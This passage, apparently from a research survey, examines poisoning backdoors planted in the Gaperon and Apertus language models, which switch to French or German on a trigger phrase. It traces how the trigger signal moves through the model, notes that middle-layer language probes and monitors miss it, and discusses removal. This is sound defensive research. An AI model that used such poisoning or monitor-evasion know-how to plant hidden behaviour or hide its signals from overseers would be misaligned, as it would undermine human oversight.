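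The main results have the same gap, because *Gaperon* reports neither clean accuracy nor near-trigger accuracy. It is less safe to assume that clean accuracy is close to 100% here than for most models, because about a third of the 8B model's training data was French. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that so much French made the language a default mode for these models. It would be unsurprising if they occasionally switched to French unprompted, and this would make the planted switch harder to notice.

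Indirect evidence suggests that such slides are rare. Antoun and colleagues tried to make the 8B model switch without the trigger by adding signals to its internal values as it continued English prompts. Many of these signals had almost no effect, so those results are close to the model's normal behavior. In one set of these tests, at most 2% of the continuations were in French and none were in German. This is consistent with a clean accuracy of about 98% or better. It also suggests that the German trigger may be better for studying false alarms, because German is so rare in the training data that an unexpected German continuation would be hard to attribute to the model's normal behavior.

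It is less clear how the model reacts to other Latin phrases. Lasnier and colleagues built ten fake triggers for each language, each with the same number of tokens per word as the real one, and used them as a baseline for locating the parts of the model that respond to the real trigger. They found that the model responds differently to real and fake triggers, but did not measure how often a fake one makes it switch languages.

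### Apertus

The other family is Apertus, which the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. Its models have 8 and 70 billion parameters and were trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. In an appendix to *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe writing 50 poisoned conversations in which a user asks a question in English, adds a trigger, and gets a reply in German. The trigger is the made-up word "chuela2502" between exclamation marks and angle brackets. Each conversation appeared twice in the pretraining data, so the trigger appeared 100 times, compared with 25,600 times for each of Gaperon's triggers.

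Hernández-Cano and colleagues chose a small dose of poison to avoid side effects in a model meant for general use, and because success with so little would be especially worrying. They added the poison only in pretraining to see whether the behaviour survived the later stages that turn the model into an assistant. They also planted false facts about Pokémon, with 50 documents for each fact, to see whether these would override the correct facts elsewhere in the data.

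The team published all of this material, along with texts for studying memorization, such as random strings and invented personal details. The dataset is listed at about 498,000 rows under the project's account, swiss-ai, on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The trigger conversations can make up only a tiny part of it.

The appendix gives no success rate for the trigger. The only published test appears to be in a footnote by Antoun and colleagues, who found that the trigger did not work reliably in the released models. They describe their tests as early and give no rates or details of the prompts. They suggest the trigger failed because there were very few examples, which is plausible, since 100 exposures is fewer than the 250 documents used to produce the gibberish result.

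The models may also have learned the switch and then lost it, either later in pretraining or in the training that followed. Or the test prompts may have differed too much from the planted conversations. Poor German is an unlikely cause, because German is the third most common language in FineWeb-2, the web collection that supplied Apertus's multilingual text. The project's measures against memorization are probably not the cause either. During pretraining, the developers left about one token in 50 out of the training objective, which stops a model from reciting long passages word for word. Answering in German after a trigger requires no recitation, and the models could still learn it from the other 98% of the tokens. Testing the intermediate checkpoints, which the project also released, could show whether the trigger ever worked.

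Combining the two families would put the smallest effective dose between 100 and 25,600 examples, a range too wide to be of much use. Even that range may not hold, because the families differ in the trigger, the format of the poisoned text, the number of repetitions and the mix of languages, any of which could move the threshold.

Apertus version 1.5 came out in July 2026. It continues the pretraining of version 1.0, according to *Build on Apertus*, the page for Hack Apertus, a series of programming events based on the model. It therefore starts from weights already trained on the poison. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) does not mention the poison dataset among the main sources for version 1.5. The dataset could still have been used, because the summary describes only large datasets individually and refers readers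 elsewhere for the full list. Nobody appears to have published a test of the trigger in version 1.5. If the switch did not work reliably in version 1.0, a failure in version 1.5 would not show that further training had removed it.

### Testing detectors on models with a known trigger

Gaperon may be most useful for testing methods of finding backdoors. In a real investigation nobody knows whether a trigger exists, so a search that finds nothing could mean that the model is clean or that the method failed. With Gaperon, researchers know both trigger strings and what they do, so a method that finds neither has failed. The three model sizes also let researchers check whether a method that works on a small model still works on a larger one.

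Antoun and colleagues used the 8B model in this way. In one experiment, they trained their analysis tool on text that contained no triggers, to imitate an investigator who suspects a backdoor but does not know the trigger. They could then compare the results with those from training on text that included the triggers.

Gaperon is less suitable for measuring how often a detector raises a false alarm. That requires clean models, ideally ones that match the poisoned models in everything but the poison, but the developers poisoned every model they released. Researchers can use clean models from other families, but these also differ in training data and language balance, so a detector might flag Gaperon only because an unusually large share of its training data is French.

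It may also be an easy target, because its triggers work almost every time and were trained in with a large amount of poisoned data. An attacker who managed to plant only a few hundred examples might produce a weaker backdoor. Apertus's training data certainly contains poison, but the released models may have no working backdoor. A good scan of the data should find the 50 poisoned conversations, even though a good test of the model's behaviour might correctly find nothing.

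## What happens inside the model when the trigger appears

Poisoned training might have built a separate pathway that does nothing until the trigger appears, or the trigger might act through the parts of the model that normally control the output language. A defender could remove a separate pathway and leave the rest of the model intact, but removing the parts that control language would also damage the model's ordinary French.

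The results of two studies of Gaperon seem to conflict. *Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) found that the triggers act through many of the attention heads that also carry the choice of language when no trigger is present. Kulumba and colleagues found that the French trigger's signal passes through much of the model in a form that language classifiers cannot detect.

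### How researchers trace a signal through the model

Gaperon-8B processes text in 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. At each token's position, the model keeps a list of 4,096 numbers called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its results. Each layer has 32 attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network), which transforms the numbers at each position separately. After layer 31, the model converts the numbers at the last position into a score for every possible next token.

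Activation patching shows which of these components carry the trigger's effect. For each test, Kulumba and colleagues ran the model three times:

1. They ran it on an English prompt ending in the trigger and saved the internal values.
2. They ran it on the same prompt with the trigger corrupted, usually by putting random noise in place of the numbers that represent its tokens. The model then favoured English again.
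3. They repeated the corrupted run, but overwrote the values of one component with those saved from the first run.

If the third run moves back towards French, that component carries some of the trigger's effect. To measure how much, Kulumba and colleagues used their French-minus-English score, known as the logit difference (LD):

Recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_triggered − LD_corrupted) × 100%

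The median prompt scored +5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with the trigger corrupted, a gap of 6.4. If copying one component into the corrupted run raised the score to +3.1, a rise of 4.0, the recovery would be 4.0/6.4, or about 62%. A component that carries none of the signal would leave the score at −0.9, a recovery of zero.

### Heads that carry both triggers and ordinary language

Lasnier and colleagues used patching to make two lists of attention heads for each Gaperon size, then compared them. They took 1,000 English passages, split each into an opening and a continuation, and had another model translate both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish.

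To identify the trigger heads, the researchers gave Gaperon an English opening followed by either the real trigger or a fake one, and measured the probability of the first token of the French or German continuation. In the fake-trigger runs, they replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output from the real-trigger runs. They listed the heads whose replacement raised this probability most. Averaging removes whatever is specific to one passage, such as its topic, and keeps what the trigger does consistently.

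They identified the language heads without using a trigger. They compared French openings with English ones, again scoring the first token of the French continuation, and did the same for the other three languages.

They kept the ten strongest heads on each list and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads on both lists by the number of different heads on either. With ten heads on each list, the index can take only a few values:

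| Heads on both lists | Different heads in total | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 14 | 0.43 |

The overlap index between a trigger's heads and the heads for the same language ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three model sizes. In the 8B model, it was 0.33 to 0.43, which means five or six of the ten heads were the same. Two lists drawn at random from the model's 1,024 heads would have an average overlap index of about 0.005. Even in the 1B model, which has half as many heads, two random lists would share at least three heads in fewer than one in a thousand draws. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, gave the top of the range as 0.66, but Lasnier and colleagues lowered it to 0.43 in the version for a workshop at ICML, a major machine learning conference.

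However, random lists are an easy baseline to beat. Some heads in the later layers may affect the next token in almost any task, and would then appear on both lists even if they had little to do with language. Comparing the trigger heads with the heads for an unrelated task would test this. Lasnier and colleagues also acknowledge that the cutoff of ten is somewhat arbitrary.

Other results make a connection with language more likely. The same heads tend to matter for all four languages, with each pair sharing between five and eight heads in the 8B model. Nobody planted a trigger for Italian or Spanish, so the poisoning is unlikely to have created this shared group. Lasnier and colleagues also took the head that overlapped most in each model and measured the cosine similarity between its average output after a trigger and its average output after ordinary text in the same language. Cosine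 similarity is 1 when two sets of numbers point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. It ranged from 0.37 (French in the 8B model) to 0.80, apart from 0.13 for French in the 1B model. The similarity between French and German outputs was much closer to zero. The head therefore produces output specific to the language, and its output after the trigger is roughly the same, though the match is far from exact for French.

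A head's presence on both lists doesn't prove that the language switch depends on it. Lasnier and colleagues tested this in the workshop version by disabling the shared heads and measuring how much worse the models became at predicting the foreign continuation. For German, all three models got worse, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. For French, disabling the heads made almost no difference in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the large amount of French in the training data gave these models other ways to produce French.

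The evidence for reuse is therefore stronger for German than for French. Patching the shared heads makes French more likely, so they carry some of the French trigger's effect, but the larger models can apparently switch to French without them. The German test measured how well the models predicted a given continuation, so it does not show how often disabling the heads would have stopped the switch.

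### The path of the French trigger

Kulumba and colleagues traced one trigger, the French one, through one model, Gaperon-8B. They ran most tests on 100 English prompts and repeated the main tests with the trigger's nine tokens shuffled, which removed nearly all the effects. They divide the trigger's path through the model into three phases.

In the first phase, attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information about the trigger, initially spread over nine tokens, at the last position. Restoring the residual stream at all nine positions in a corrupted run recovers the whole effect even at layer 0. Restoring only the last position does very little until about layer 3, but recovery then rises steeply around layers 4 and 5. Lasnier and colleagues also found that the 8B model has a stable representation of both triggers at the last trigger token within about the first eighth of its layers.

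No single attention head is responsible for this. Kulumba and colleagues tested the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 one by one. The strongest recovered only 2% to 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%. Other backdoors can depend much more on one head. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), disabling single heads in the critical layers of a different model cut attack success by 38% to 60%.

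This gathering process may explain why Gaperon's trigger still works when its words are reordered but not when its tokens are shuffled. Kulumba and colleagues propose that the heads first combine the three tokens of each word, which works only if those tokens are in the right order. The heads then add the results for the three words into the residual stream at the last position. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so the signal is much the same whatever the word order. This fits the results for four of the five wrong orders. The fifth, a full reversal, works less reliably, and they suggest that its words may land in positions that clash with what later heads respond to. They did not identify which heads handle which word, so the explanation remains an inference.

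In the second phase, from layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays at the last position and hardly any component adds to it. The exception is the attention in layer 17, which recovers 22% of the effect on average, though the amount varies greatly between prompts. Its role is unclear, because switching it off did not reliably prevent the model from favouring French. Another test suggests that layer 17 still draws on the trigger tokens, so the model may not have finished gathering the trigger information by layer 7.

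In the third phase, the MLP in layer 31 turns the signal into higher scores for French tokens. It recovers about 62% of the effect, nearly three times as much as the attention in layer 17.

The noise used to corrupt the trigger could have distorted these figures. When Kulumba and colleagues inspected ten outputs from corrupted runs, six were broken text, such as repeated characters or fragments of code, rather than English. They repeated the main tests with common English words in place of the trigger tokens. The results from layer 7 onwards changed by about three percentage points. At layer 3, however, restoring the last position recovered 47% of the effect, compared with 1% when noise was used. They argue that the noise had left the heads in the next few layers with nothing usable to combine. The 62% for the last MLP is therefore fairly robust, but the layer where the first phase begins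 is less certain.

### Why everything passes through one position

Kulumba and colleagues also reversed the patching procedure. They ran the model with the real trigger and, one layer at a time, replaced the residual stream at the last position with its corrupted version. This removed about 95% of the trigger's effect when the corruption used English words. When it used noise, the figure exceeded 100%, meaning the score fell below that of a fully corrupted prompt. They call the last position a serial bottleneck because the signal has no route around it.

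Some of this result follows from how transformers work. A transformer computes the next token from the last position, so corrupting that position in one of the final layers will disrupt almost anything that affects the next token. Corrupting it in the first layer removes the last token of the trigger, leaving the trigger incomplete. Corrupting it in the middle layers is more informative, because later attention heads could in principle copy the trigger again from the eight earlier tokens, but they do not do so well enough to restore the language switch.

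The patching experiments in both studies measured only the first token after the trigger. Once the model has written a few French words, it may continue in French because the latest text is French, as it would after any French text. The bottleneck may therefore exist only while the model is switching languages, and a defence that targets it would need to act before the first French word.

### What the language probes missed

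Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes to test whether the signal resembles French inside the model. A linear probe multiplies each number in the residual stream by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into the probability that the text is French. They trained a separate probe for each layer on 30 pairs of English and French sentences with the same meaning.

The probes identified ordinary French text as French in every layer. After the trigger, the probability they assigned to French was close to zero from layer 17 to layer 26 and rose to nearly 1 only at the end. The signal must be present in those layers, because corrupting the last position in any of them stops the switch. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that it travels in a subspace orthogonal (at right angles) to the direction that the model naturally uses to distinguish French text from English. A probe for one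 therefore cannot detect the other.

The experiments provide stronger evidence that the probes miss a signal which affects the output than that this signal is orthogonal to the natural French direction. Kulumba and colleagues measured that direction by subtracting the residual stream for each of 30 English sentences from that for its French translation, then averaging the differences. The average is meaningful only if the differences point in roughly the same direction, which they did only in layers 0 to 5. Kulumba and colleagues concede that the direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, and that there is no stable axis there for the signal to be orthogonal to.

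Even an exact right angle between the trigger's signal and the direction for French would be weak evidence of anything unusual. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. The two could therefore be orthogonal simply because nothing in training pushed them to align.

The probes also had very little training data. Many different boundaries can separate sixty sentences in 4,096 dimensions, and each probe learned only one. A probe trained on thousands of varied sentences might detect the trigger's signal, although Kulumba and colleagues report that simple nonlinear classifiers missed it too.

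Middle layers can retain information about language even when it is hard to detect. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) studied 21 ordinary models. In some of them, two dimensions account for nearly all the variation in the middle layers. Probes limited to those two dimensions identified a text's language no better than chance, but probes using the remaining dimensions were 96% to 99% accurate. Gaperon was not among the models, but a similar pattern there could explain how Kulumba's probes recognised French in layers where the average French direction was unstable.

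The most important caveat may be that the probes learned to tell French text from English text. A triggered prompt contains English and some Latin but no French, so a probe that labels it English is arguably right about what the model has read so far. The model could store the language it is about to write separately and in a different way. A good control, which Kulumba and colleagues did not run, would be an English prompt that openly asks for a French translation. If the probes also labelled that prompt English in layers 17 to 26, the hidden signal would be a normal feature of changing language rather than specific to the backdoor.

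Work on ordinary models makes that explanation plausible. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) converted the internal values of Llama3-8B into predicted words at each layer. Even when the model answered correctly in Arabic or Chinese, the middle layers' predictions were mostly English, and the correct language became dominant only in the last few layers. This method differs from a probe, and the prompts were already in the target language. Still, the result shows that the upcoming language can be hard to detect until late in the model, even when there is no backdoor.

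### Whether both accounts can be true

The two studies are easiest to reconcile if each describes a different part of the model. Most of the heads that Lasnier and colleagues found for the 8B model's triggers are in the upper third of its layers. The head that overlaps most with ordinary language is in layer 27, just after the last layer where the probes miss the trigger's signal. The signal could therefore pass through the middle layers undetected and then reach the components that normally produce French. Kulumba and colleagues propose something similar, that the last MLP processes the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way, but they did not test this directly by patching that MLP with values from ordinary French text.

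One would expect such a meeting in the late layers. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) found in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* that the middle layers of ordinary multilingual models use much the same internal features for every language, while the late layers specialise in producing a particular language. According to *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025), one model switches into the target language within its last four layers and another within its last three.

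Kulumba and colleagues found that almost no component between layers 8 and 30 strengthens the trigger's effect, yet the language heads described by Lasnier and colleagues lie in that range and make French more likely. The difference may be due to the small effect of each head. In the 8B model, the strongest single heads raise the log-probability of the French token by roughly 0.3, which makes it about 35% more likely. Restoring the whole residual stream at the last trigger token raises the log-probability by around 4, which makes the token more than 50 times as likely. A language head might therefore supply less than a tenth of the total, and an effect that small could easily be missed given the negative values and wide error bars in Kulumba's results.

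The teams also used different comparisons and scores. Lasnier and colleagues compared the real trigger with Latin-like fakes and scored one specific French token. Kulumba and colleagues compared it with noise or common English words and scored French tokens as a group. Only the comparison with noise or English words would reveal a head that responds to any string of Latin, while the single-token score would more clearly reveal a head that helps pick a particular French word.

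The results for layer 17 are some evidence that the two studies are detecting the same mechanism. Lasnier and colleagues found that one of the layer's heads is among the strongest for both the French and the German trigger, and Kulumba and colleagues independently found that the layer's attention contributes 22% of the effect. But layer 17 is also the first in a run of layers where the probes can't detect French, so the trigger's effect on individual heads is not confined to the layers where they can.

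A more decisive experiment would remove the hidden signal in layer 26 and check whether the language head in layer 27 stops responding to the trigger. If the head stopped responding, the hidden signal would be what activates it; otherwise, the model would have two partly separate routes to the same output.

### A follow-up by the same group

The closest thing to a replication is a later study by Antoun and colleagues, which shares most of its authors with the two earlier papers and also used Gaperon. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's internal values as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A single feature might respond to French text, for example, or to the trigger. Unlike Kulumba and colleagues, they included the German trigger and the 1B model. They could not reliably train autoencoders on the 24B model.

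Antoun and colleagues looked for features that are active at the end of the trigger but not on ordinary text or on English requests for a translation. They scored each feature with F1, which reaches 1 only if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on nothing else. They then tested whether removing the ten best candidates from the model stopped the switch. These are the best results for layer 15 of the 8B model:

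| Source of the features | Best F1 | Largest fall in French output | Largest fall in German output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.00 | 2 points | 1 point |
| MLP | 1.00 | 2 points | 4 points |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 79 points | 92 points |

All three sources contain features that detect the trigger almost perfectly, but only removing features from the residual stream stops the switch. A feature's ability to detect the trigger is therefore weak evidence that it causes the switch. The result agrees with Kulumba's finding that the signal passes through the middle of the model in the residual stream, with little contribution from individual components.

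Adding one of the candidate features to the residual stream can also induce the switch. At layer 15, this made the model continue 89% of ordinary English prompts in French. In a separate series of tests, it worked on 54% of prompts at layer 22, well within the layers where Kulumba's language probes detected no French. This supports the claim that those layers can carry a signal for French which the probes miss. It does not prove that the signal is specific to the trigger, because Antoun and colleagues tried up to ten candidates in each run, and the one that produced French may not have been the best detector.

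The researchers could not induce German in the same way, which they attribute to the small amount of German in the training data. That cannot be the whole explanation, because when they trained autoencoders on text without triggers, one feature in the residual stream at layer 15 made the model write German on 93% of prompts. The features they selected for the trigger may therefore have been the wrong ones to use.

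The two triggers also appear to share part of their mechanism. In the autoencoder that gave the best French result, the same feature was the best detector of both the French and German triggers. In the 8B model, the triggers shared at least one strong detector in 13 of the 27 layers that could be compared, while in the 1B model they shared none in any layer. Lasnier and colleagues found a similar trend, with the triggers sharing three of their top ten heads in the 1B model, five in the 8B and six in the 24B. Larger models may therefore develop a general response to triggers and handle the choice of language separately.

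All of this work concerns a single model family, and no independent team appears to have repeated any of it. A useful next test would be to study a language-switching trigger in a model trained on far less French than Gaperon, which would have fewer alternative routes for ordinary French.

### What this means for monitoring

A monitor that reads the language of the text from the middle layers would probably miss Gaperon's French trigger. One that reads it from the last layer should catch the switch, but not until the model is about to write a French word. That is only a few words before an ordinary language identifier would detect the switch from the output.

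Lasnier and colleagues suggest watching known components, such as the language heads, for unusual activity, but they did not build or test such a monitor. Unusual activity is hard to define. One would also expect strong activity for French on an English prompt when a user asks for a translation, so an alarm would have to take the request into account.

In other cases, gradual changes might give an earlier warning of a switch. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports that, in five models, a feature for Chinese grew stronger over the tokens leading up to an unplanned switch to Chinese. Gaperon's French trigger gives less opportunity for early warning because its signal forms only at the trigger's last token, immediately before the first French word.

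A monitor can use the features Antoun and colleagues found to distinguish the trigger from a translation request, with almost no errors on their test data. But they needed prompts containing the real trigger to find those features. Someone who has such prompts already knows the trigger and could block it with a simple text filter.

### What this means for removal

The studies suggest several ways to disable the switch, none of which is yet a practical repair. Corrupting the last position reliably stops the switch, but a defender would need to know when to do it, and that position also carries everything else the model needs to choose its next word. Kulumba and colleagues warn that this can turn the output into nonsense, but they did not measure on a large scale how much it damages the model, including its normal French.

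Disabling the shared attention heads makes the 8B and 24B models worse at German in general, including German that a user has asked for. It hardly affects their French, so the French trigger still works.

Removing features from the residual stream is more promising. In Antoun and colleagues' best runs, it cut triggered French from 82% to 3% of continuations and triggered German from 92% to zero. English then made up 89% of continuations after the French trigger and 97% after the German one. Passing the model's values through the autoencoder without removing any features had already weakened the switch, which accounts for a small part of the improvement.

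Removal worked less well in other runs. With a larger dictionary of features, it left 28% of the continuations in French and returned only 47% to English. The language identifier assigned the remaining quarter to neither language, which may mean the text was garbled. Antoun and colleagues measured only the language of the continuations, not their quality or the model's ability to write French on request, so the side effects of even the best repair are unknown.

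A defender who doesn't know the trigger could instead push the model towards English whenever English is the expected language. Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025), in *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, did this in the last two layers of small ordinary models and reduced the mixing of languages in their output by 63% to 99%. But a slightly stronger push could turn fluent text into endless repetition, and they had to find the right strength separately for each pair of languages. Nobody appears to have tried this on a planted trigger. Because the push comes in the last layers, it might work even though the signal is hidden in the middle layers. It would leave the backdoor in place, though, and the defender would have to switch it off whenever a user wanted French.

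## Language switches in models without a backdoor

Gaperon's triggers act partly through the attention heads used for ordinary language choice, so a language switch caused by a backdoor may look much like an ordinary error. Testers need to know how often models with no known backdoor switch languages, and in which direction. The rates vary widely. Llama 3 70B Instruct, an open model Meta released in 2024, gave no fully Korean replies to the Korean prompts in one benchmark but answered every English prompt in English.

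### The Language Confusion Benchmark

Those figures come from Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), who made the first systematic measurements in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*. Their Language Confusion Benchmark covers 15 languages in two settings. In the monolingual setting, a user writes in one language and implicitly asks for a reply in the same language. In the cross-lingual setting, the user writes in English and asks for a reply in another language, for example "Respond in French".

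A language identifier checks each line of a reply, except very short lines. The line-level pass rate is the share of replies in which every line is in the right language. Replies that pass then go through a second check for stray words, which gives the word-level pass rate. For languages such as Arabic and Chinese, this check looks for English dictionary words. For languages in the Latin alphabet, it looks only for characters from other scripts, so it would miss a stray French word in an English reply.

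These are the line-level pass rates for five of the twelve models:

| Model | Monolingual average | English prompts | Korean prompts | Cross-lingual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0% | 100% | 0% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0% | 98.5% | 100% | 81.4% |
| Mistral Large | 69.9% | 99.0% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Command R | 98.6% | 99.5% | 100% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 100% | 100% | 92.4% |

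The researchers worked at Cohere, which makes Command R. Stray words from another language were a smaller problem. For languages in non-Latin scripts, most models had monolingual word-level pass rates above 96%, though Mixtral 8x7B managed only 74%. Models failed more often on complex prompts. In the cross-lingual setting, GPT-4o passed about 97% of the time on two sets of simpler prompts and 82% on a complex set.

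The switches planted by Souly and colleagues and in Gaperon and Apertus all start from English, so the English column is the most relevant background for them. No model in the benchmark scored below 98.5% in English, or about three failures in 200 replies, and the language identifier may have misjudged some of those. Most language confusion goes from another language into English.

### Measurements of newer models

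Later figures are hard to compare because studies count different things. In *TLPO* (2026), the word pass rate is the share of all generated words that are in the right script, while the word-level pass rate of Marchisio and colleagues is a share of replies. If every reply had 100 words, with one in the wrong script, the first measure would be 99% and the second would be zero.

*Language Confusion Gate* (2025) reports how often commercial models used the wrong script on a benchmark designed to expose this fault. Erroneous Latin letters appeared in 0.67% of responses from GPT-5-Chat, 0.35% from Claude Sonnet 4 and 5.07% from Qwen3-235B. Erroneous Chinese or Japanese characters appeared in 2.27% of Qwen's responses and none of Claude's, so the unwanted language is not always English. This measure cannot detect a switch from English to French or German, because all three use the Latin alphabet.

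*Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) is the broadest test of models from early 2026. It tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on long pieces of writing in 141 languages. All five kept almost perfectly to the requested language when it was among the best-resourced, and clear differences appeared only in the two groups of languages with the least data. Errors by the language identifier probably don't explain the gap. It gave the exact expected label for only 86.5% of reference texts, but it did no worse on the languages with the least data.

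Mukherjee and colleagues also estimate that ChatGPT replies in the wrong language more than 40 million times a day. They multiply 2 billion daily queries by an error rate of at least 2%, which is based on GPT-4o's benchmark scores. The true number is probably much lower, because many of those queries are presumably in English, where GPT-4o had a line-level pass rate of 100%.

### Reasoning models that mix languages

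Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps switch language far more often than the answers do. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, met the problem in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model they trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Its reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, they added a language-consistency reward:

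Reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

A 1,000-word chain of thought with 50 words in another language scores 0.95. The developers added this score directly to the reward for a good answer.

When a smaller model was trained without the extra reward, the language of its reasoning became less consistent over time. With the reward, it stayed stable. The reward left maths scores comparable but slightly lowered coding scores. Despite the reward, DeepSeek-R1 may reason and even reply in English when a question is in neither English nor Chinese.

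*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) traces language mixing to reinforcement learning that checks only whether the final answer is right. On Chinese versions of 500 maths problems, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had no such training, switched language in 8.8% of its responses. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the same developer, did so in 77.4%, with about seven switches per problem. Most were brief, since only 4% of its tokens were not in Chinese. On the English versions, it switched in 0.6% of responses.

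DeepSeek-R1-Zero switched languages on fewer Chinese problems than DeepSeek-R1 (10.9% against 27.1%), even though it was trained without a reward for language consistency. Li, Xin and colleagues suggest that this is because they always took the most likely next token instead of sampling.

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* that final answers mostly stayed in the user's language even when the reasoning did not. Language mixing was most common when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese, and it increased with task difficulty.

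In some models the answer changes language too, and very suddenly. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) told models to reason and answer in the language of each maths problem, at four levels of difficulty. With Bengali problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered in Bengali 98.1% of the time at the lowest level and 0.5% at the next. With Telugu problems, its rate of reasoning in Telugu fell from 99.2% to 11.7%. The three non-reasoning models showed no such collapse in their answers. Neither did Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which kept its answers in the right language but never reasoned in Arabic.

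### Whether mixing helps

Li, Xin and colleagues blocked all English tokens while QwQ-32B-Preview solved Chinese maths problems, and accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. Some of that drop may come from the blocking itself, which forces the model to use less likely tokens. But the same restriction improved accuracy on fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. Presumably the model handles that material best in Chinese, so switching to English lowered its accuracy.

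Other results also suggest that mixing languages helps when the model switches to one it handles better. When Wang and colleagues forced models to reason about Hindi logic puzzles in the Latin alphabet, accuracy was 44% to 115% higher than with unrestricted reasoning. Shafique and Marchisio found that accuracy on Swahili problems rose from 4.5% to 35.7% at the harder level where the model stopped using Swahili.

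How a model mixes languages may also affect its accuracy. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) examined reasoning from 17 models in 23 languages. Correct answers were more common when the switched words had the right meaning, and less common when the switches came at irregular intervals. These are correlations, and a problem that is hard for the model may cause both erratic switching and a wrong answer.

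Mixing languages can improve accuracy, so developers have a reason not to train it out completely. A tester who reads a model's reasoning as well as its answers should therefore expect many harmless language switches.

### Why ordinary models change language

**Imbalance in the training data** is probably the most basic cause. Models are trained on far more English than most other languages, so English words are often a likely continuation even when the text is in another language. Reinforcement learning can strengthen this tendency. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) describes reasoning that reverts, as training proceeds, to the language that dominated pretraining. That language isn't necessarily English. Lin and Jurgens found that models often reasoned mostly in Chinese when prompted in Arabic, Hindi or Thai, although none of these languages is related to Chinese or shares its script.

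**English-centred fine-tuning** has the clearest experimental support as a cause. In tests by Marchisio and colleagues, the base version of Command R had a monolingual line-level pass rate of 86%. Fine-tuning on English instructions alone lowered it to 78%, while making 10% of the fine-tuning data multilingual raised it to 98%. English-centred fine-tuning also explains the odd result for Llama 3 70B. On six languages that the fine-tuned version handled badly, the base model passed 95% of the time and the fine-tuned one 12%. Nie and colleagues likewise found that multilingual fine-tuning nearly eliminated unintended language switches in the smaller Llama3-8B.

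A model usually picks each token at random from a shortlist of likely ones, and a higher **sampling temperature** makes it pick the less likely ones more often. When Marchisio and colleagues raised Command R's temperature from 0 to 1, its word-level pass rate fell from 97% to 87%, and to about 75% in Japanese and Chinese. At nine points where Chinese replies slipped into English, the shortlist held an average of 3.6 tokens, compared with 1.6 elsewhere, so the slips tended to occur where the model had several plausible continuations. Even at temperature zero, where the choice isn't random, a model can still switch languages because the most likely token is sometimes in the wrong language.

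**Long contexts** are a weaker explanation. Marchisio and colleagues sorted their complex prompts by length and found no clear pattern, though the median prompt had only 159 words and they cut replies off at 100 tokens. The evidence for long outputs is better. Li, Xin and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview switched slightly more often per token as its reasoning grew longer. But harder problems need longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain both the length and the switching.

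**Foreign text in the prompt**, such as a retrieved document, can make a model reply in a language other than the user's. Li, Xu and Xie (2025), in *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave two small models questions along with passages containing the answer. In one setting with Chinese questions, changing the passages from Chinese to English cut the share of replies in Chinese from 92.0% to 68.4%. Even when the question and passage were in two different non-English languages, most of the replies that drifted were in English, so the models were not simply copying the passage's language.

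**Names and quotations** account for many of these cases. In the same study, 55% to 74% of the drifted replies involved a name in an unexpected spelling or script. Lin and Jurgens found that models also switch languages when they quote part of a prompt in its original language, which is often appropriate.

A single irrelevant sentence can have a similar effect. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, put one fixed Hindi sentence before 500 English trivia questions. The sentence said it was unrelated to the question and should be ignored. Llama-3.1-8B, which nobody is known to have poisoned, still used Devanagari, the script of Hindi, in 58% of its replies, even at temperature zero. The other four models did so in at most 1.2%.

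### When a change of language is correct

Many language switches happen because the model was instructed to switch. A user may ask for a translation, or write in English and request an essay in Korean. A company can also instruct its chatbot to answer in German whatever language customers use. A tester who sees only the customer's message would count the switch to German as unexplained.

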